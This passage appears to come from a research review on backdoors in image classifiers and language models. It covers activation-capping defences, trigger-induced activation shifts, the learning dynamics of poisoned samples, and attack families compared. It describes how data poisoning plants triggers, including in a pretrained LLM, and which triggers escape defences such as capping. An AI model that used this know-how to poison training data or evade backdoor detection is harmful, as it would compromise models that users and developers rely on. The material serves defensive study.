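Cheng and colleagues' defence caps each neuron's activation at its own limit. It lowers these limits as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on clean images. A uniform rule, such as capping every neuron at the 98th percentile of its clean activations, worked less well against advanced attacks. They argue that such attacks use neurons that also process ordinary image content. Removing such a neuron would damage clean predictions, but capping it can leave its normal range intact.

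### Reversing the shift

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, move the activations back instead of cutting them off. Their method builds on the observation that a trigger shifts the activations of different images in a similar direction. In a backdoored ResNet-18, the activations of a neuron in the penultimate layer had clearly different distributions for images with and without the trigger, while in a clean network the two distributions were almost the same.

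They prove a result for a small two-class network with one hidden layer, whose activations are normalised with a stored mean and variance. Clean inputs form two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, centred on −μ for the source class and μ for the target class. Triggered inputs form a third cloud, centred on −μ + ε. If the triggered cloud is as wide as the clean ones, the shift can be corrected without changing any trained weight, by subtracting w_j·ε from hidden node j before the normalisation, where w_j is the node's weight vector.

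The theorem concerns partial corrections, measured by α. At α = 0, the activations of triggered inputs match those of clean source inputs, and at α = 1 they are uncorrected. As α rises, the network assigns a steadily smaller share of triggered inputs to their true class. The proof requires that each class's error rate is below one half, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that the activations of triggered inputs are no more spread out than those of clean inputs.

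This ties the attack's success to the shift without requiring any activation to be extreme, since the shift could be large in a few nodes or small in many. The theorem also concerns only which class the model predicts, so it does not show how confidence changes.

### Capping activations without changing weights

The most informative test for extreme activations is MM-BM, the defence that Wang, Xiang and colleagues published with their detector MM-BD. It caps each activation a at κ, replacing it with min(a, κ), and leaves the weights unchanged, so any drop in the attack's success must come from the caps.

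To choose the caps, the method minimises

D + λ · Σ_l ‖κ_l‖,

where κ_l is the list of caps in layer l. D is the average squared change in the logits of a few clean images, so the first term keeps clean predictions as they were while the second pulls the caps down. The weight λ goes up whenever accuracy on those images is at least 95% and down whenever it is lower. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the caps applied to three convolutional layers, the 1st, 5th and 9th, with one cap for each filter.

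With 20 clean images per class, the results for attacks on all source classes were:

| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch of random noise | 99.9% | 1.8% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| 3×3 patch of a single colour | 98.4% | 5.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| One pixel changed by 75/255 | 91.3% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 88.3% |
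| 3×3 noise patch blended at 20% opacity | 96.9% | 9.9% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| Chessboard pattern, every second pixel changed by 3/255 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 91.1% | 90.7% |

This is strong evidence that attacks using the first four triggers depend on activations above the range the network needs for clean images. The caps barely affected the chessboard pattern. On GTSRB, with a different architecture, they reduced its success rate only from 99.8% to 78.2%.

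### Why the chessboard survives

Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that the chessboard trigger slightly changes the activations of many neurons. It changes each pixel too little to produce a large activation in any one neuron, so training has to spread the backdoor across many.

A comparison with the single-pixel trigger makes this plausible. On a 32×32 colour image, the chessboard changes 1,536 of the 3,072 pixel values by 3/255 each, and the single-pixel trigger changes three values by 75/255. The two changes have similar Euclidean lengths, 0.46 and 0.51. If a first-layer filter covers 3×3 pixels and its weights have length one, the chessboard can change the filter's output by at most about 0.05 at any position, but it can do so at all 1,024 positions. The single pixel can change the output by up to 0.5, but only at the nine positions whose window contains it. A cap can therefore remove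 the single pixel's few large changes far more easily than the chessboard's many small ones.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also checked the idea by choosing a second set of caps using triggered images labelled as the target class. These caps show how high the activations must go for the trigger to work. For the patch, some filters needed much higher caps than they did for clean images. For the chessboard, the two sets of caps were much closer.

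This fits their account but doesn't settle it, because the caps covered only three layers. The many small changes could still add up to a few extreme activations deeper in the network, perhaps even among the penultimate features. Neural Attention Distillation, a defence that retrains the weights, reduced the chessboard backdoor's success to 3.0% with 250 clean images per class, although clean accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

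MM-BD finds an unusually large maximum margin in most chessboard networks, so such a margin evidently does not require extreme activations in those three layers. Triggers often produce a large margin through extreme activations, but they can also do so through many small changes.

A backdoor can also depend on large activations without giving its target class an outlying maximum margin. A simpler version of the simulated attack on MM-BD only lowered the target class's maximum margin, and the networks with the strongest penalty escaped detection. MM-BM still reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.3%.

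### Caps that target the margin

MM-BM lowers the caps themselves, in the hope that the margins will follow. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, penalise the margins directly. Their method, maximum-margin activation clipping (MMAC), minimises

D + λ · M,

where M is the average of the largest margins that the capped network allows for each class. It alternates between two steps. With the caps fixed, it searches for inputs with the largest margins, as MM-BD does. With those inputs fixed, it adjusts the caps to shrink the margins.

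They also tested an extension, MMDF, which runs the original and the capped network side by side. It flags an image if the two predictions differ, or if the predictions agree but the difference in confidence is abnormal compared with clean images. With 50 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, the attack success rates were:

| Trigger | No defence | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.41% | 1.49% | 2.21% | 0.09% |
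| Blended patch | 95.08% | 3.45% | 4.00% | 1.24% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96.25% | 9.85% | 4.24% | 2.66% |
| Input-aware | 94.26% | 1.57% | 1.70% | 3.37% |
| Clean-label | 94.13% | 1.79% | 1.74% | 0.01% |
| Chessboard | 99.26% | 81.77% | 26.19% | 0.45% |

MMAC does much better than MM-BM against the chessboard and roughly as well against most other triggers. But MMAC's chessboard average of 26.19% has a standard deviation of 36.49 percentage points, so the caps must have stopped the backdoor in some networks and left much of it working in others. Even the same pattern apparently does not always work through the same internal mechanism.

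The MMDF result is one of the few here that directly concern confidence. The capped network still assigned the target class to about a quarter of chessboard images, yet fewer than one in 200 chessboard images passed both of MMDF's tests. Nearly all of that quarter must therefore have shown an abnormal difference in confidence between the two networks. This suggests that large activations make the network more certain about a chessboard image even when it would assign the target class without them.

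Wang, Miller and Kesidis support the method with an approximation for small additive triggers. A trigger v can raise the target logit by at most roughly ‖v‖ times the length of that logit's gradient. Above a cap, an activation no longer changes with its input, so capping can shorten the gradient and lower this limit. If the limit falls far enough, the classifier predicts the source class, but the argument doesn't guarantee that it will. The approximation is best suited to faint triggers like the chessboard, but the chessboard results were the least consistent.

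Large activations also occur in networks without backdoors. The same researchers trained clean CIFAR-10 networks on data in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Here they chose the caps by minimising the cross-entropy on a small balanced set of clean images plus the margin penalty. Capping raised test accuracy from 73.36% to 80.98%, mainly because the network recognised rare classes more often. Most of this gain did not come from the margin penalty, since accuracy on evaluation data was 80.09% without it and at most 80.80% with it. Capping activations evidently also helps when a network favours a class only because it is common.

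### Transformers

Few studies have directly measured feature length on triggered inputs, and recent work on transformers has mostly measured directions or logits. Length also matters less in a standard vision transformer, which rescales its features to a fixed spread just before the last layer, then multiplies each by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. This limits how much feature length can vary between images, so a trigger has to raise the margin mainly by changing the features' direction.

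Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether a single direction in activation space carries the backdoor. They estimated the direction by averaging the difference in activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images, as Abad's group did for a ResNet. They then used 33 vision transformers on which the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. When they added the direction to the activations of clean images in one layer, the models classified 93.7% of those images as the target class on average. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the true class for 53.8%.

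In another test, they removed the direction from the weights, so the layers could no longer produce output along it. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only one attack, a blended overlay on CIFAR-100, still worked. The backdoor therefore needs this direction in most of these networks. But the test removes the whole component along the direction, whatever its size, so it can't show whether the trigger inflates that component.

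The most detailed recent measurements come from language models that classify text. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger and recorded the target logit minus the source logit. For three attacks on Google's Gemma-2-9B, this difference was 15 to 27 higher in the poisoned model on triggered text than in the clean model on clean text.

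With a phrase as the trigger, the logit difference shifted by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone shifted the clean model's logit difference by 0.5, and the poisoned weights alone shifted it by less than 0.1 on clean text. The other 18.2 appeared only when the two were combined. The final margin is smaller than such a shift because part of the shift has to cancel the source class's original lead.

To see what produced it, Zeng and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of features, few of which are active at once. They multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the logit difference. This ignores what later layers do, so the contributions are approximate. Four examples show how differently the features behaved:

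| Type of feature | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean text | Poisoned model, trigger | Contribution to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 4.34 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 5.47 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.22 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.73 |

The interaction feature fits the idea of inflated activations, since it is almost inactive until the poisoned model receives the trigger. But the largest contribution in the table comes from a feature that the trigger suppressed. Across three models and three datasets, interaction features made up 47.0% of the most influential features in relabeling attacks, and suppressed features another 25.5%. An upper limit on activations cannot restore the missing activation of a suppressed feature.

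Zeng and colleagues' own intervention works in both directions. They select the features whose activations differ most from those on clean text and replace their values with the ones a reference model produces for the same input. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, the attack success rate fell to 15.4% or less in every setting, and clean accuracy barely changed.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying enough activations from a clean model would make almost any network behave like the clean one. Clamping also lowers inflated features while restoring suppressed ones, so it cannot show how much of the margin depends on each.

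## How fast learning of the trigger contributes to saturation

Networks often fit poisoned samples within the first few passes through the training data. This suggests that saturation occurs because the network learns the trigger early and spends the rest of training becoming more confident on triggered inputs. Experiments support early learning for most attacks. Whether this early start causes the high final confidence depends on how quickly the logit margin grows once the network has learned a pattern.

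### Loss curves for poisoned and clean samples

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 in nine ways and trained a small residual network, WideResNet-16-1, on each version. They plotted the average cross-entropy loss on poisoned and clean samples after each epoch (one pass through the training set). For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of them, including a patch and a blended overlay, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were the stripe attack of Barni's group and two attacks that manipulate the network's internal features.

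Attacks with higher success rates had steeper curves. The loss on patch-poisoned samples also fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, because otherwise the attacker would need many more poisoned samples.

In the BackdoorBench study, Wu and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger network, PreAct-ResNet18, with patch, blended overlay and stripe triggers. In most cases the loss again fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, especially with higher poisoning rates and stronger triggers. With the patch, however, it fell more slowly on poisoned samples than on clean ones, although the attack success rate was high by the end.

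Wu and colleagues suspect data augmentation, the practice of randomly shifting, cropping or flipping training images. A random crop can remove a small patch from an image. Li and colleagues trained their backdoored networks without augmentation, and the patch was among the triggers those networks learned quickly. This fits the explanation, although the two groups also used different networks.

A common augmentation for 32×32 images adds a four-pixel border and then crops a random 32×32 window. The window has nine possible positions in each direction. It completely misses a 3×3 patch in the image's bottom right corner when it is in either its two highest or its two leftmost positions. The patch is therefore missing from 32 of the 81 possible crops, or about 40%.

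A poisoned sample whose patch has been cropped out is a mislabelled picture. If the attacker poisons 10% of every other class, about 4% of the crops that show no patch have the target label. The best probability for the target class on such a crop is 0.04, which gives a loss of about 3.2 when the label is the target. A network that recognised every visible patch but did not memorise individual pictures would therefore still have an average loss of about 1.25 on the poisoned samples. With this kind of augmentation, a loss curve that falls slowly could come from missing patches rather than slow learning of the visible ones.

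Networks also don't always learn the trigger of a clean-label attack sooner than ordinary image content. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* selects the training images with the lowest loss early in training, and Wu and colleagues applied this rule to the clean-label attack of Turner's group. All 500 selected images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training set, so at the higher rate every image in the target class has the trigger. At 5%, half of the class is clean, and those images are easier to classify by content than the poisoned ones, which the attacker altered to make their content less useful.

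### Consistent gradients

Most explanations for fast learning start from the trigger's regularity, which makes the updates from different poisoned samples add up instead of cancelling. Wu and colleagues measured this agreement with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of a parameter's average gradient divided by the variance of its gradient across samples. When the trigger was a blended overlay, the ratio was much larger for poisoned samples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tried, especially in early epochs. Poisoned samples also had much larger gradient norms. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, there were too few poisoned samples to dominate the updates.

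They also counted how often the network classified a training sample correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. When the trigger was strong and the poisoning rate high, this happened less often with poisoned samples than with clean ones.

The gradient comparison does not isolate the trigger's effect, though, because the poisoned samples all have the same label while the clean ones have ten. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute the agreement to the shared label. If so, gradients from clean images of a single class should also agree more than those from a mixture of ten classes. Comparing poisoned samples with clean images of the target class would have been more informative.

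The gradient norms may not be separate evidence either. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues describe the measure as the norm of the average gradient. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so this norm would also be larger for samples whose gradients align, even if their individual gradients were no larger.

The earlier version also reports that both measures were smaller with more poisoned samples or a stronger trigger. Cross-entropy would produce this pattern if the network had already fitted the poisoned samples, because a sample's gradient shrinks as the probability of its label approaches 1.

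### Simplicity bias and the decoy branch

Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple predictive features before complex ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested where in a network the backdoor forms. They added a shallow two-layer branch to a WideResNet-16-1, connecting the image directly to the classifier, and averaged its probabilities with those of the original deep branch. They then trained both branches together on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for five epochs.

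For each of five attacks, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the deep branch in the early epochs. After one epoch of training with a patch trigger, most poisoned samples formed a tight cluster in the shallow branch's features. In the deep branch, they were more scattered and often lay near their true classes.

Simplicity bias predicts this result, but the shallow branch also had the advantage of an attention mechanism, which learns a map of important image regions and multiplies the features by it. The researchers included it to help the branch learn triggers quickly, so the experiment does not separate the effects of simplicity and attention.

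Zhu and colleagues describe the result as "winner-take-all", meaning that once the shallow branch fits the trigger, little error remains for the deep branch to learn from. To check this, they compared the loss gradients at the two branches' logits. Before training, the gradients had about the same size and direction. Within six epochs, the shallow branch's gradient on samples poisoned with the patch was more than 20 times as large as the deep branch's. For the stripes and for PCBA, another clean-label attack, it was more than 1,000 times as large. On clean samples, the ratio stayed near 1.

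Part of this comes from averaging probabilities instead of logits. If a branch gives the label a probability of p, the gradient at its logits is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 0 or near 1. The deep branch could therefore have fit the poisoned samples even with a ratio of 1,000. The largest ratios came from clean-label attacks, where the image content supports the label, so the deep branch may already have given the label a probability near 1. In an ordinary network, all the features contribute to a single set of logits and share the same error signal.

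The split between the branches is also temporary. Zhu and colleagues point out that the deep branch eventually memorises the backdoor unless something prevents it. Their defence discards the shallow branch after 200 epochs and uses extra loss terms to keep the backdoor out of the deep one. Without these terms, the attack success rate was still 99.9% for the patch and 98.5% for the blended overlay. The defence's weighting rule may have contributed to these high rates, since it gives the deep branch more weight on samples that the shallow branch predicts confidently.

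A backdoor can also form mainly in the deep branch. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues simulated an attacker who optimises the trigger to keep the shallow branch from learning it. The deep branch reached a success rate of 99.84%, and the shallow branch reached 55.59%. A backdoor therefore does not need a simple path through the network, although such a path makes early learning easier.

### Competition between features

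Winner-take-all dynamics also occur within a single network. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. Suppose every image in a class has one feature and only some have a second. Once the network can classify the images by the first feature, images with both have little loss left, and the network learns the second feature slowly or not at all. In one experiment, the researchers brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, and learning brightness slowed or prevented the learning of other features.

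*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example, a two-layer network that sorts points in a plane into two classes. The network uses both coordinates when no straight line separates the classes. If the points are shifted slightly so that a line does separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, although the vertical pattern is still there.

The gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the target class. With ten classes and equal logits, 1 − p is 0.9. Once the trigger alone gives the target class a margin of 5, 1 − p falls to 0.057, about one-sixteenth as much. This shrinks the gradient for every feature of the same images, including the trigger, by the same factor. Starvation can therefore explain why the network relies on the trigger and neglects other features, but it does not make the trigger's margin grow.

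It also requires the competing features to occur in the same images and support the same label. Relabelled samples contain no natural features of the target class, so nothing in them competes with the trigger in this way. In a clean-label attack, the image's content also supports the label, and the network may learn that content before the trigger. This could be one reason the loss on stripe-poisoned samples fell more slowly.

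### How the margin grows over time

A simple model can show how much learning the trigger early contributes to saturation. Suppose all poisoned samples have the same penultimate-layer features h, which do not overlap with those of clean samples. There are ten classes, all logits start equal, and training changes only the last layer's weights, so h stays fixed.

1. Gradient descent raises the target logit at a rate proportional to 1 − p and lowers each of the other nine logits at one-ninth of that rate.
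2. The margin m therefore grows as dm/dt = k(1 − p). The constant k is proportional to the learning rate, the poisoning rate and the squared length of h.
3. With equal losing logits, 1 − p = 9 / (e^m + 9).
4. Substituting this and integrating from m = 0 gives e^m + 9m = 1 + 9kt.
5. For large margins, e^m is much larger than 9m, so m ≈ ln(9kt).

The margin never stops growing, but each further step takes much longer than the last:

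| Margin m | Confidence p | Training time needed (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 2,457 |
| 15 | 0.999997 | 363,000 |

Training ten times as long, or learning ten times as fast, adds only about 2.3 (ln 10) to the margin. If a slowly learned pattern has a margin of 5, one learned ten times as fast has a margin of about 7.3, and its confidence is about 0.994 instead of 0.943. The exact equation gives a margin of 7.5 because the term 9m still matters at this stage. If the slower pattern already has a margin of 10, its confidence is 0.9996, and the faster pattern's is 0.99996.

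A pattern that starts earlier but doesn't grow faster afterwards gains even less. Suppose the network begins to learn the trigger after 2 epochs and a natural feature after 20, both with the same k. After 25 epochs, the trigger's lead in margin is about ln(23/5), or 1.5. After 100 epochs, the lead is about ln(98/80), or 0.2.

Lowering the learning rate during training can preserve more of the lead. In their baseline training, Li and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 20 and 70. The 80 epochs after the first cut are equivalent to 5.3 epochs at the original rate, so the final lead in the example is ln(23.3/5.3), or about 1.5. This lead would raise a confidence of 0.943 to 0.986.

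### What the logarithmic rule assumes

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that growth is logarithmic for linear classifiers when a linear boundary can separate the classes. For two classes, with the labels folded into the inputs, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training sample a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t. The result also extends to more than two classes.

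The starting weights do not affect ŵ, so a head start can change only the remainder. Under some further conditions, the remainder's limiting effect on the margins does not depend on the starting weights either.

Under the theorem, lasting gaps can also come from differences in the samples' margins under ŵ. A tenfold increase in training time adds 2.3 to the margin of a sample whose margin under ŵ is 1, and 6.9 if its margin under ŵ is 3. In the earlier linear example, a trigger strong enough for the hardest image left the target class with margins of 4, 8 and 12 on three images. If those weights point in the direction of ŵ, the three margins keep the ratio 1:2:3 as they grow, so the overshoot on easy images grows too. This gap depends on how the data are arranged, regardless of which pattern the network learned first. Clean images that are easy to classify also gain larger margins this way.

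The logarithmic rate also depends on a fixed step size. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution much faster if the steps grow to compensate for the vanishing gradients. Adaptive optimisers, which adjust their own step sizes, may therefore follow a different rate.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, eventually stops the margin from growing. In the simple model it adds a term −λm to the growth rate, and the margin settles where the two terms balance. The final margin then depends on learning speed but not on starting time, and a tenfold increase in k raises a final margin of 10 only to about 12.1.

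Deep networks also change their features during training, which the model leaves out. If the features of poisoned samples grow along with the weights, k increases with the margin m. If k is proportional to m, for example, the margin still grows roughly as the logarithm of time, with a smaller correction. Poisoned samples also contain evidence for their true classes, which the trigger has to outweigh before the margin becomes positive.

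### Clean samples catch up

Early learning of the trigger can explain a lasting gap in confidence only if clean samples don't catch up later in training. Li and colleagues report that many clean samples also have a low loss if training continues past about 20 epochs. In one test, they trained networks for 20 epochs on data with 10% patch-poisoned samples, then selected the 1% of training samples with the lowest loss. Poisoned samples made up 26% of this group on CIFAR-10, 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB.

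A random selection would contain 10% poisoned samples. If every poisoned sample had a lower loss than every clean one, the selection would contain only poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, most of the samples that the network fitted best were clean. The test covers only the samples with the lowest losses, so poisoned samples may still have had a lower average loss than clean ones.

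To keep the two groups apart, their defence reverses the sign of a sample's loss whenever it falls below 0.5, which means that the model gives the sample's label a probability above 0.61. Training then pushes the loss back up. This stops the loss on clean samples from converging, but the loss on poisoned samples drops too quickly for the rule to stop it. On all three datasets, the 1% of samples with the lowest loss were all poisoned, but this clear separation depended on holding the clean samples back.

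Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that poisoned samples had a larger lead over clean ones when the trigger was a blended overlay on CIFAR-10. Most of the low-loss samples in their ResNet-18 were poisoned, but some clean samples had similar losses, so no fixed threshold could separate the groups exactly. Their loss was proportional to 1 − p, which saturates along with the confidence, so samples with similar losses could still differ in margin.

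Poisoned samples reach near-zero loss first, and many clean training samples follow. The head start therefore contributes to saturation, but it does not by itself explain a lasting difference between triggered and clean inputs.

### Triggers that arrive late

An attacker can also introduce the trigger after the network has learned natural features, which reverses the usual order. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) tests this in semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no labels. The researchers trained two models on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, one from scratch and the other starting from weights trained on clean ImageNet pictures. The attack was much less successful on the pretrained model, especially during the first 100,000 iterations. The researchers conclude that a trigger gains influence less easily once the natural features are well established.

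More poisoned samples can overcome this disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues report results for vision transformers of three sizes that an attacker fine-tuned on ImageNet pictures, some of which carried a patch trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack's success rate was below 0.2% in the two smaller models and 97% in the largest. At 10%, it was 97–98% in all three.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an even later example, in which a language model was trained on just five poisoned batches after 142,000 steps of clean pretraining. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and after 995 clean steps the model performed about as well on standard benchmarks as the clean one. A backdoor can evidently succeed without being introduced early. These experiments measured success rates, so they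 do not show whether late triggers also produce smaller margins. A direct test would vary when the poisoned samples enter training and compare the final logits.

### Why planting a trigger is cheap

Seddik and Seddik address the related question of how strong a trigger must be when few samples are poisoned. In their single-neuron model, success depends on πα² if the neuron is effectively linear and on πα⁴ if its squared part learns to detect the trigger, where π is the poisoned share of the source class and α is the trigger's strength. To keep the success rate constant as π falls, α must therefore grow as π^(−1/2) in the linear case but only as π^(−1/4) when the squared part detects the trigger.

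The success rates follow from two formulas. Let S be the distance of each class mean from the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. For a rare trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, with α measured in the same units,

linear: success = Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · πα² / (πα² + 2)),

detector: success = Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · πα⁴ / (πα⁴ + 4)).

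With S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of about 93%, the trigger strengths needed for a 90% success rate are:

| Poisoned share of the source class | Linear model | Model with a trigger detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

In both cases the poisoning changes clean accuracy only by order π², so it is hard to notice. Seddik and Seddik also applied the model to the digits 3 and 8, using class means and variation estimated from MNIST. With π = 1% and α = 1, the success rate was 0.97 with the detector and 0.15 without it.

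This theory explains why a weak trigger can work, but not why softmax saturates, because it uses squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. As the trigger gets very strong, the weight on the squared feature shrinks in proportion to 1/α², so the detector's contribution levels off. The success rate also levels off, at Φ((1 + S²)/S), or 98.5% in the example. The attack fails on the remaining inputs because of noise along the difference between the classes, however strong the trigger is. The theory also describes only the end of training, so it does not predict whether the neuron learns the trigger first.

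Seddik and Seddik suggest that their result may explain why, as Souly's group found, the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the amount of training data. The result matches this finding only partly, because the formulas require a fixed poisoning rate for a trigger of fixed strength. The number of poisoned samples would therefore have to grow in proportion to the dataset. If the number stayed constant while the dataset grew, the trigger would have to become stronger.

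The order of training steps may be part of what the theory leaves out. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each poisoned batch, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to reach the same success rate. They suggest that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, but also on how many successive gradient steps include them.

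## Patch, blended, warping and clean-label attacks compared

The four families overlap. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) divides triggers into local patches and whole-image changes such as overlays and warps. Clean-label attacks can use either type, since Turner's group used a patch and Barni's group used whole-image stripes. A difference between two families can therefore come from the trigger's shape, the labels or some other part of the experiment.

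Studies also differ in whether they measure confidence, the logit margin, or stability (whether a prediction stays the same when the image or the network changes).

### Patch triggers

All the explanations predict saturated outputs for a patch on relabelled images, because the pattern is regular, rare in clean images and needed to override the image's content. The network can therefore devote features to it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues reported that two of their backdoored networks appeared to have learned convolutional filters dedicated to the trigger.

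The evidence is also most complete for patches. Wang, Yao and colleagues found slightly higher confidence on patch-poisoned samples than on clean ones, and patch predictions stayed stable when researchers blended, brightened or rescaled the input. Wang, Xiang and colleagues repeated their margin-based test, MM-BD, outside CIFAR-10. It detected noise patches in all 30 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and in 9 of 10 trained on TinyImageNet. It also detected single-colour patches in 90% of the CIFAR-100 networks and 87% of the GTSRB ones. Yu's group later had much less success with the same detector. The main exception is that the loss on patch-poisoned samples fell slowly during training in one benchmark that used data augmentation.

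### Blended triggers

Raising an overlay's opacity strengthens the trigger and weakens the image's own content, and both effects should increase the target class's margin. At low opacity, the overlay changes each pixel only slightly, so the network has to add up many small changes. We therefore expect large margins without extreme activations in a few neurons. The chessboard pattern, which is added rather than blended, behaves this way.

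The evidence on confidence comes mostly from training samples. Li, Koren and colleagues recorded near-zero loss on blended samples early in training, which means the network was already nearly certain of their labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues found significantly higher average confidence on poisoned data than on clean data for Refool, which also uses overlays, in the form of reflections.

MM-BD detected the blended trigger in all 30 GTSRB networks and most CIFAR-10 networks. That trigger was a 3×3 patch at 20% opacity, so the result shows that a faint patch can produce an outlying maximum margin, but leaves open whether a cartoon or noise pattern spread over the whole image does the same.

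### Warping triggers

WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but how the pixels change depends on the picture. Suppose the warp gives a pixel the colour of its left neighbour. A pixel in a plain blue sky stays the same, while one at the edge of a white wing may go from dark to bright. The poisoned samples therefore share no fixed pixel pattern, and their training updates should be less similar than those from patched samples. If similar updates make a trigger easy to learn, warps should be harder to learn than patches.

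Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on 100 classes of ImageNet in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*. They warped one image, recorded how each pixel changed, and added the same change to every other image they poisoned, which turned the warp into a fixed pattern. All three patterns they made this way had higher success rates than the real warp at every poisoning rate they tried. At low poisoning rates, such as 1%, the difference exceeded 30 percentage points.

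They also prove a theorem about confidence, replacing the network with kernel regression as Guo and colleagues do. The expected confidence in the target class is at least as high for a fixed trigger as for one that varies between images, provided the attacker poisons the same images in both cases. Intuitively, an image with the fixed trigger shares that trigger with every poisoned sample, whereas an image with its own trigger may share it with none of them.

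The theorem fits the experiment but applies only loosely to WaNet. It assumes the trigger is added to the pixels, but a warp is not additive. Unlike kernel regression, a deep network can also learn features that detect a warp wherever it occurs. The inequality also allows the two confidences to be equal, so it does not imply that warped images get low confidence.

WaNet also differs in its extra training images, which Nguyen and Tran gave perturbed warps but left with their true labels. The network must classify a 1 with the trigger warp as a 5, but a 1 with a slightly different warp as a 1. If it fits both with a margin of τ, the difference between the two logits must change by 2τ over a very small change in the image. This need not limit the margin on triggered images, but it should make predictions sensitive to small changes in the warp.

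The margin results are still strong. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten networks with WaNet and ten with an input-aware attack, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 in each case. The attacks had success rates of 96% and 99%, respectively. MM-BD detected all ten WaNet backdoors and eight of the ten input-aware ones. The researchers suggest that triggers with different pixels still share features deeper in the network. Capping the activations cut WaNet's success rate to 8.7% and the input-aware attack's to 12.3%, which supports this explanation.

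MM-BD computes its margins on optimised inputs, so they don't measure how stable the model's predictions are on real warped images. The most detailed evidence on that stability comes from experiments with dropout.

### What dropout does to triggered predictions

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's activations, usually during training to reduce overfitting. In *PSBD*, published at the CVPR 2025 conference, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it after training to see which predictions stayed the same. Their main experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with 10% of the training images poisoned.

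They first measured each image's uncertainty in a standard way, by running it through the network several times with dropout on. They averaged the probabilities, took the class with the highest average, and used the standard deviation of that class's probability across the runs as the uncertainty. They expected low uncertainty for poisoned samples because earlier work had found triggers easy to learn.

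With BadNets, uncertainty was clearly lower on poisoned samples than on clean images, and the difference stabilized later in training. With WaNet, uncertainty on poisoned samples sometimes matched or exceeded that on clean images. The supplement reports lower uncertainty on poisoned samples for most other attacks, but slightly higher uncertainty for Adaptive-Blend, a blended attack designed to make poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones. When the researchers also tripled the pixel values, uncertainty was only slightly lower on samples from Adaptive-Blend and Turner et al.'s label-consistent attack than on clean samples.

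Li and colleagues then ran each image through the model three times with dropout on and counted how often the predicted class changed. At a suitable dropout rate, the predicted class of poisoned images hardly ever changed under either BadNets or WaNet. Predictions for clean images changed about 80% of the time, almost always to the target class.

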